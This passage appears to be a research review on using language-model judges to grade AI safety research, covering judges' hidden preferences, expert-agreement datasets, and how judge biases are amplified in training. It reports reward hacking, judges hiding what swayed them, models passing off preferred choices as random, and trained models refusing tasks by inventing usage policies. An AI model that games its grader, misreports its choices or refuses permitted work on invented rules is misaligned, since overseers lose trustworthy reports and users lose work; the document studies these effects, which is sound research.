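More recent evidence shows that a model's stated preferences can affect a choice that should not depend on them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to rate leisure activities. In a separate conversation, they asked the same models to choose at random between two activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to choose the activity they had rated higher, and mostly presented the choice as random.

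That is direct evidence of a link between what a model states and how it chooses. But preferring one activity to another is different from forecasting what AI will do. A judge could expect alignment to fail without preferring reports that predict failure.

A judge could also have a preference that its forecasts don't reveal. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. A judge might similarly favour the conclusion that its developer's safety methods work, but the study didn't test this.

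Betley and colleagues tested grading by giving coding agents a file of answers that were all written by one model but labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with the names of more capable models. They mostly gave no sign that the names had influenced them, so a judge's own explanation is weak evidence that its preferences did not affect a grade. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

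### When the grading rules are silent

A judge may also have a view about what good work requires, which matters most when the rubric doesn't specify this. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, using essays from a mock Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers using the same official rules and model solutions.

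The examiners disagreed sharply on three answers to one question about company law. Each answer reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that decided the case. The rules did not specify whether this omission made the reasoning unusable or only incomplete. The table gives scores out of 10 from the examiners and from the three judges the researchers studied most closely.

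| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

These three judges all noticed that the section was missing but disagreed with examiner A about how much that mattered. Of all 26 judges, 22 gave the three answers an average of at least 5, which is in or near the range of examiners B and C. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, with an average of 2.33, but it gave one of the answers 5.5, so no judge consistently reproduced the minority reading.

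Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with a human panel, which favors judges that follow the majority reading. Suppose a developer picks the judge whose scores are closest to the examiners' average. On these three answers, a judge that copied examiner A would differ from the average by 3.7 points, while one that copied examiner B would differ by 1.6. The developer would therefore reject the first judge, even though the rules allow its reading.

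A judge that gave all three answers 5.5 would do even better, missing by an average of 0.4 points, although no examiner came within a point of 5.5 on the first two answers. Choosing a judge this way can therefore favor compromise grades that no expert supports.

This does not explain why none of the 26 judges took the minority reading, because the researchers did not choose the judges for their agreement with this panel. The models may have learned similar standards from similar training data, which would make their verdicts weaker evidence than 26 independent ones.

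The finding rests on only three answers to one question, and the minority reading came from a single examiner. On the other 12 answers, the examiners agreed with one another about as much as the three judges in the table did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete). A larger panel might show that many examiners share A's reading, or that almost none do.

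The bar examiners agreed that the conclusions were right and disagreed only about how much the omission mattered. Graders of alignment research could face a similar choice when a report describes experiments on current models but never discusses whether the results will apply to stronger ones. A grader who expects alignment to be hard may treat that omission as a fatal flaw, while a more optimistic grader may see it as minor. A judge's view on the disputed question could then affect the grade by changing what the judge counts as good reasoning, even if it never considers whether it agrees with the conclusion.

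*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes the general problem, in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the debate that people would normally have about it. For example, "balanced" could mean giving both sides equal space or giving each side the space its evidence deserves. The paper also warns that many models may settle on the same meaning. Its argument is mainly conceptual, and the bar-exam study provides a small measured example.

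### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the conclusion of a report on AI risk and compares the grades. The studies above either change the arguments along with the conclusion, use isolated statements, or concern other subjects.

In the basic edit, one version of the example report would conclude that current methods will probably work for much more capable systems, and the other that they probably will not. Both would express the same confidence and describe the same experiments.

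*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) instructs a rewriting model to make exactly one change to a scientific sentence, keeping the facts, the style and nearly the same length, and adding no reference to a source. The study uses these instructions to make sentences claim more than their evidence supports, but most of them would also work for edits that change a sentence's conclusion.

A fair judge should still give the two versions different grades if the evidence favours one conclusion. The experiment therefore needs to change the evidence as well. These invented grades show how the results might look:

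| | Concludes that methods will probably fail | Concludes that methods will probably work |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence mostly of failures | 8 | 5 |
| Evidence mostly of successes | 6 | 7 |

The two reports whose conclusions fit their evidence average 7.5 and the other two average 5.5, so this judge gives 2 points for a conclusion that fits. But the pessimistic reports average 7 and the optimistic ones 6, so the judge's own view on the disputed question also shifts the grade by 1 point in favor of pessimism.

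The two sets of evidence would need to be equally strong. If the failures were more convincing than the successes, a judge that graded only on the evidence could produce the same grades. Experts from both sides of the dispute should therefore check the evidence before it goes to the judge.

The experiment should also show whether the judge can assess the fit at all. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models strong and weak arguments for and against two policies, and most did not reliably distinguish the strong from the weak. A judge with that problem would give few or no points for fit, so its view or the report's style could affect the grade more.

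Detecting small effects would require a large sample. If scores varied randomly as much as they did in the peer-review experiment on confident and hedged papers, a study would need about 600 pairs of reviews from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 95 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two versions.

The researchers would also need to ask each judge for its stated view on the same question, in several different wordings, and compare it with the graded view. The comparison could be hard to interpret if models agree about alignment as closely as they do about extinction. If nearly every judge is slightly pessimistic and rewards pessimism, the researchers can't tell whether the view causes the reward, because the judges might just prefer cautious conclusions.

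Telling some judges to adopt a different view would create more variation. An outside opinion can change a grade, as when a false expert note in *Grounded but Not Immune* lowered one score from 0.99 to 0.70. But this kind of test measures the effect of an opinion given to the judge, and the judge may grade differently when left alone.

A clear preference for one conclusion would not always be a bias, because the judge may be drawing on relevant evidence that the report leaves out. If the rubric covers only whether the report's evidence supports its conclusion, that outside evidence should not earn one side extra points. Grading whether the conclusion is true requires the judge to use its own view, so on a contested claim it will reward the experts who share that view.

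## How closely do judges match experts on AI safety arguments?

Experts who disagree about whether current alignment methods will work can still agree that a particular argument about them is bad. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on this. Experts rate one argument at a time against a stated position, and a language-model judge is scored on how closely its ratings match theirs. Judges match the experts fairly well, though less closely than a second expert does. On TASTE, a newer test in which judges choose between AI safety research proposals, even the best models score barely above chance.

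### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Philosophers have never settled whether it is true. Suppose a critic objects that the theory fails when the total good is infinite. The objection matters if the defender applies the theory to every case, but hardly matters if the defender has limited it to cases where the total is finite. A reader can see this without having a view on utilitarianism.

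Each item in LMCA pairs a position with a critique of it. Raters give the critique seven scores between 0 and 1, and two of them do most of the work. Centrality is how much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes:

refutation = centrality × strength

Suppose a position argues that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. If X were false, Z would fall to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5 and it refutes one sixth of the position. (Z falls from 75% to 62.5%.)

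The other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality. The overall score starts from the product and takes the remaining scores into account.

Two of the biases in earlier sections count as errors under this rubric. An appeal to authority adds no strength to a critique, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" does nothing to refute dualism. A critique that says a claim "is wrong" is as strong as one that says it "may not hold" if both give the same reasons, although the wording can affect the correctness score.

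One item shows how a judge can go wrong. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique opens with nearly the same words and reaches the same conclusion, but it correctly finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true along with all the others. The experts gave it 0.95 or more.

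Four to six people rated each of 52 critiques to test whether experts agree about arguments, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. They were told to change a score only for reasons related to the argument, not just because others disagreed. By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, the raters largely agreed on a critique's strength even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

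The raters' own views can still affect the scores. Under the rubric, when raters cannot practically verify a claim, they score its correctness by how likely they think it is. Suppose the position is that alignment methods will keep working because they have worked on every model so far, and the critique is that a more capable model could recognise tests and behave well only during them. An optimist and a pessimist should agree that the critique attacks something central, but they may disagree about its strength, which depends partly on how likely they think such behaviour is. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that it caused much less disagreement than differences in how people interpreted the texts.

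### How close do the models come?

By August 2026, LMCA had 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a judge's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Adding 0.1 to every rating does not change the score. This is sensible, because otherwise a judge could improve its score just by guessing how harsh the raters are on average.

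Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 85, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The square of 0.85 is about 0.72, so a perfect judge could account for only about 72% of the variation in the ratings.

LMCA makes up 60% of that index. The rest comes from a test of whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another (20%) and a set of decision-theory questions (20%). Claude Opus 5 had the highest total on 10 August 2026, with 73.6 against an estimated maximum of 91. Its LMCA score must be at least 56, which is what it would need if it had perfect marks on the other two parts. Cooper and colleagues put the best LMCA scores well below 85, but the scores are rising, and the team loosely expects models to approach the ceiling from about August 2027.

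The comparison with a second expert used an earlier version of the dataset, on which GPT-5 was the best model. Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper had both rated 209 of the critiques. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by a weighted average of 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other colleagues' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

### Training a judge on the ratings

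In August 2026, LMCA researchers tested whether training on the expert ratings could improve a judge. The experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, used the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B, which rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. The judge's rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Training moved that probability towards digits near the expert's rating and penalized small errors much less than large ones.

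The main measure was ranking error, averaged over all pairs of critiques of the same position. When a judge puts a pair in the wrong order, the error is the gap between the expert's ratings of the two critiques. A pair in the right order counts as zero. In the original paper, random ratings had an error of 0.173 and GPT-5 had 0.080.

The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five ways, and training reduced the error every time. It closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training helped more. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used fewer critiques.

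Most of the gain came from bad critiques. These figures are for critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored at least 0.9 before training | Scored at least 0.9 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge overrated both model-written and human-written critiques, but it gave top scores to about 17 of the model-written ones and only 4 of the human-written ones. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, though the numbers are small.

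One possible explanation is that the judge mistakes fluent, confident prose, which language models write a lot of, for good reasoning. This could be related to some judges' preference for their own model family.

The other explanation is the way the dataset was built. The LMCA team had language models write many critiques and had its best judges rate them all. It then added to the dataset some that the judges disagreed about and some that they rated highly, including some they were wrong about. A worthless critique was therefore more likely to be included if a judge had rated it highly.

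A made-up example shows that such a filter could produce the whole gap. Suppose that judges overrate 10% of worthless critiques, whoever wrote them. If the team keeps every overrated model-written critique but only 27% of the others, the overrated share of what it keeps is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27 × 0.90) = 0.29

The human-written critiques, which don't go through the filter, stay at 10%. The real filter was probably much weaker than this. The team also chose critiques by hand for variety and wasn't looking for ones that would fool Qwen in particular.

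The researchers then tested the judge on reworded critiques. Both before and after training, it rated them almost the same as the originals, and the trained version kept its advantage. Training must therefore have taught it more than to recognise particular phrases. But the judge may still be responding to style more broadly, because a confident tone, a tidy structure or a habit of making generic points can survive rewording. The test also does little to separate the two explanations, since a reworded critique should still fool judges whether it relies on its content or on a tone that the rewording preserves.

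When the critiques were translated into Mandarin, which changes more of their surface wording, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early. In a follow-up, longer training reduced the error on Mandarin critiques, but this was on a split where the shorter training had already helped with Mandarin, so the result doesn't explain the two failures.

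The fall from 29% to zero could also have happened because the judge learned to mark down anything that looks model-written. Model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak, so doing this can improve a judge's score. A better check would compare the judge's scores for good model-written critiques and good human-written ones, before and after training. This matters for judges of research agents, which need to distinguish good model-written work from bad.

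### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a judgement that AI safety researchers often have to make, whether one proposed project is better than another. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

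At first, the researchers hardly agreed at all. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
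| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion raised agreement only when combined with the confidence filter, perhaps because researchers learned from talking which of their judgements were reliable. Partners persuading each other would not have raised these figures, since each comparison is with people outside the conversation. Averaging partners' pre-discussion scores gave only 57% agreement, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging could not.

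The last row is based on only 18 comparisons. To get more, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals for different questions. Often no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew one score for each proposal from the outside researchers who had scored it. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, they had 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. The estimate could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which surplus pairs they dropped.

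The 77% therefore applies only to cases in which one researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. Without those filters, experts agreed on the better of two proposals only slightly more often than expected by chance.

A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and 17% from misreading a proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but claims about how future AIs will behave are contested. Filtering for agreement probably removes many of the pairs that depend on such claims, which makes TASTE weak evidence about how judges handle them.

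Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best score would still have been about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result is not strong evidence of skill. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which is somewhat better evidence.

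The ranking also depends on the instructions. These scores come from asking each model to predict a particular researcher's preference. When the models gave their own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose to 62% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

When both proposals were for the same question, the models often focused on how well each one answered it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs.

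The models also valued different things from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers predicted the researchers' choices moderately well (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51), so the models could apparently recognise a quality that the researchers valued. But novelty had little to do with the models' own choices. They tended to pick the proposal they considered more important, and their ratings of importance hardly predicted the researchers' preferences.

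### Learning one person's outlook

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA. That is a problem for anyone who wants to train judges on expert ratings as a remedy for their biases. A simple way to break down a rating is

rating = quality + outlook + noise

where outlook is whatever a rater consistently adds or subtracts because of their own views. With many raters who think differently, the outlooks tend to cancel out. With one rater they can't, so a judge trained on the ratings learns the outlook along with the skill. Testing it on new arguments won't reveal this if the same person rated those too, because copying the outlook raises the test score.

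One critique in LMCA shows how much the choice of rater can matter. It responds to the position that a lack of money does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, while Cooper gave it 0.35. They still disagreed after discussion, because their scores depended on how compelling they found the example. A judge that copied Cooper would give this critique about half the score the other three gave it.

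Only three of the 52 critiques in the agreement test ended with disagreements that large, so such cases may be rare. But most of the raters worked together on the same project, and Cooper and colleagues say other raters might have produced different results. People sceptical of AI risk could well disagree with these raters more often, especially about AI.

The 679 ratings beyond the first for each argument allow a partial check. Researchers could test whether training moves a judge towards Cooper's ratings on arguments where Cooper and a second rater differ. The reported results of the fine-tuning experiment do not include this comparison. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also uses one person's ratings as the standard, comparing models' scores on 287 LMCA positions with that person's scores.

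TASTE draws on more people, but three of its ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of those three supplied 38. All ten came from one AI safety fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share assumptions about which risks matter and which methods are promising.

A rater's outlook probably matters most for arguments about how hard alignment will be, because so many of the claims in them can't be checked. A rater who expects alignment to be hard would tend to give higher correctness scores to critiques of optimistic positions, and an optimistic rater would do the reverse. A judge trained on either person's ratings could match its expert closely and still favour one side. Cooper and colleagues have not reported whether LMCA's ratings lean in either direction.

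## What happens to a judge's biases when its grades train an agent?

A judge that slightly favours one kind of report can still produce a useful ranking if the reports differ a lot in quality. Training an agent on its grades is riskier, because the agent keeps changing in whatever direction raises the grade. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's grade as a sum:

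grade = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's grade is the sum of the report's true quality, the judge's bias, and noise, which is whatever changes when the judge grades the same text again. Noise averages out over many reports, so a lasting rise in the average grade means that the reports have improved, that they contain more of what the judge is biased towards, or both. The training algorithm receives only the total, so it treats the two causes the same way. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. In a milder case, quality and bias both rise, and the agent improves more slowly than its grades suggest.

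Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens a habit, using a model's tendency to agree with its user as their case. The direction depends on the covariance between the habit and the reward before training starts. For a feature that a report either has or lacks, this is

covariance = p × (1 − p) × (average grade with the feature − average grade without it)

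where p is the share of reports that have it. Training makes the feature more common if the difference in brackets is positive, and that difference includes quality as well as bias. Suppose that hedged reports are better than confident ones by 0.6 points and the judge notices, but it also takes off 0.4 points for the hedges. The hedged reports still come out 0.2 points ahead, so the agent learns to hedge more. If they are better by only 0.2 points, the agent learns to hedge less, and its reports get worse.

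### How a group comparison enlarges a small bias

Most of the training runs below use the group-relative method described earlier, which rewards an answer for beating the agent's other answers to the same question. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the formula:

adjusted reward = (grade − group mean) / group standard deviation

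The peer-review scores from Macharla Vasu and colleagues can illustrate how much the division enlarges a bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions of papers an average of 4.6 and the hedged versions 4.2, and its repeated reviews of one paper had a standard deviation of 0.49. Suppose that half the reports in a group are confident and half are hedged, and that the judge sees no difference in quality. The wording then puts each report 0.2 points above or below the mean, and

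group standard deviation = √(0.2² + 0.49²) = 0.53

reward gap = 0.4 / 0.53 = 0.76

Now suppose that the judge also sees differences in quality, which have a standard deviation of 1.0 and are unrelated to the wording:

group standard deviation = √(0.2² + 0.49² + 1.0²) = 1.13

reward gap = 0.4 / 1.13 = 0.35

The same 0.4-point bias affects the agent's training about twice as much when the judge cannot distinguish the reports by quality, which is probably common with contested claims.

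These numbers are only an illustration, because they come from reviews of rewritten papers, not from a training run. One agent's reports would probably vary much less in how much they hedge than those papers did.

Averaging several grades of each report would not help, because it reduces noise but not bias. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, average eight verdicts from their judge to smooth the reward. In the example without visible quality differences, averaging eight grades would cut the noise to 0.17 and leave the bias at 0.4. This would raise the gap to about 1.5 standard deviations, so the bias would give the agent a clearer signal.

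### Training with a planted bias

The bias term is normally hard to observe because nobody knows the true quality. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a bias themselves. Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against a rubric, and a second judge using the same model added 0.5 to the grade if the answer had a chosen feature. They used the total as the reward and the grade without the bonus as a stand-in for true quality.

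The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow detailed instructions and, as a second task, to answer health questions. In each run, they planted one of four preferences: for particular words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing, or explicit praise of the answer within the answer. This self-praise is part of the text, so it differs from a judge's preference for its own output. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking.

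| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that successful answers had the feature more often than failed ones. On both tasks, the lower the ratio, the later the hacking began. The covariance formula suggests that when a feature appears mostly in poor answers, their low quality offsets part of the bonus, which would delay hacking. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the order stayed the same when the researchers repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the model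 produced the feature too rarely to learn from the bonus.

Some models that exploited a bias planted in the judge still improved, but less than they did without the bias. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, the model started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It reached 44.4 when the judge preferred particular words and fell to 36.1 when the judge preferred self-praise.

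A benchmark that uses a model judge can miss such damage. After training on instructions, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a model, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. On a test of instruction following, the self-praising model scored lower, with 23.7 against 33.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may favor some of the same features.

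The experiment shows that a small model will find and exploit a consistent bonus, but it doesn't measure how strong a judge's natural biases are. The planted bonus was large, given that a grade above 0.5 counted as success. The experiment also counted any bias Qwen3.5-27B already had as true quality.

### Rubric judges with only their own errors

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges' naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, in some runs and from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, and its grades served as a stand-in for true quality.

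Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items the model had just started earning credit for. They counted a credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows the share of new credit that was false.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

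By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit the model earned was false. The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate check on the medical runs, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

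The errors that the agent exploited concerned content more than tone. In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of an item. In 35%, the judge treated something absent or merely implied as if the answer had stated it, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. In a subgroup of 17%, the answer made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the item required. That error matters for contested claims because they are often accurate only with the qualifier. The two judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

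A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers from before training. Completeness had improved, but factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined. No item in these rubrics carried a negative weight, so an extra claim could earn points and would seldom lose any. The disagreement shows that a higher rubric score need not mean a better answer, but it doesn't prove that the answers got worse, because both verdicts came from language models.

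Some rubrics directly reward unsupported certainty. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave 15 of its 100 points for using no hedges and 20 for answering 0.0%. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

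Across 150 tasks, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers checked for dishonesty. On a harder set of 45 tasks, changing only the checker raised one rubric writer's rate from 33% to 76%. The dishonest answers also came from a model that had read the rubric and was trying to beat it. The study therefore shows which answers these rubrics would reward, but not whether an agent would discover them in training.

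### Convincing answers that are wrong

On mathematics problems, an answer key gives a better measure of true quality. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Other models also accepted more of its wrong answers after training, with Gemma's rate rising from 76% to 92% and Llama's from 48% to 57%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also finds that model judges of school mathematics are easy to exploit.

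Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main experiment by using an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is nearly always right can gain little by exploiting the judge, but nobody knows that share when the claims are contested.

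Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a fixed judge, the smaller and much weaker Flash Lite. In the simplest version of the experiment, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The behaviours it developed included authoritative language. Preliminary runs added a second role, a critic that argued against solutions. The critic's texts grew much longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length.

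Liu and colleagues moved from mathematics to general instructions, using gpt-oss-120b's scores as the standard of quality. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores rose during training while gpt-oss-120b's fell. When the judge reasoned first, the trained models scored well with gpt-oss-120b too, but they did so by refusing the task, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it and declaring the refusal appropriate. One of them, a small Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

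An invented policy, like an invented citation, appeals to an authority that doesn't exist. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing authority bias growing in training. It is also a reason for caution about using a strong judge to measure quality, because the strong judge was fooled too.

### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A particular agent may never find a serious flaw in its judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested a way to predict, before training, which flaws an agent will find. They multiplied how often the starting model produced a given kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first flaw exploited in only six of those runs.

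The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Good answers are rare there, so a bad answer that the judge accepts stands out from the other answers in its group and earns a large reward. The researchers had to raise the rates of the flaws artificially, because the small model almost never produced them by itself.

All of this concerned mathematical answers that were plainly worthless, but the reasoning may also apply to writing style. An agent that never invents sources can't learn that its judge accepts invented ones. But every report expresses some degree of confidence, which will vary within almost any group of reports, so the agent should easily discover even a weak preference for confident wording.

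### What an agent carries over to new questions

Training would do little harm if an agent only memorised what its judge liked about particular answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested what carries over in 814 training runs. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5.

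When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model learned that answer, but the mistake hardly spread to other questions. The judges' knowledge hardly spread either, since even training with the correct answers, or with a much stronger judge, corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

Two habits did spread to new questions. When the grader rewarded length, the model wrote longer answers in all eight runs. The other habit was replying "I don't know" to one kind of question. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge, which was set to accept only 35% of answers, rejected 11 of the 12. After training, the model replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously known, but it still answered nearly all questions about present-day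 capitals.

The judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct answer for the capital of the Roman Republic. At that setting it accepted only answers that it rated above 98%, so "Rome" earned no reward, while an answer rated slightly higher would have earned full reward.

Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by editing the verdicts by hand. With a more lenient judge, the model refused 5% of new questions about former-state capitals when they accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when they rejected all 12. When they prevented the model from replying "I don't know", it answered about 95% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

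The trained models also differed more in how they treated former and present-day states than their judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained on its grades refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Using a majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges shared this bias. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

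If this also happens with reports, a judge that finds one side of a dispute only slightly less plausible could train an agent that almost never takes that side. A judge's view on a dispute applies to every report on the subject, so it resembles a doubt about a kind of question more than an error about one answer. But the experiment covered short answers with a fixed reward for abstaining, and Yue and Vance did not establish whether such doubts spread in the same way in longer writing. The one other task they tried did not settle this, because the judges' rejections there did not fall on particular categories.

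### When judges prefer model-written papers

Judges may also generally prefer the way models write. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, took good computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol then compared the replacements with the human originals. They preferred the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the comparison used standard rubrics written by a language model, the model's version won every time.

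The rubrics explain part of this result. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should contain, so they rewarded sections that repeated material from the whole paper. Human authors had left out much of that material on purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in training, where completeness rose and relevance fell.

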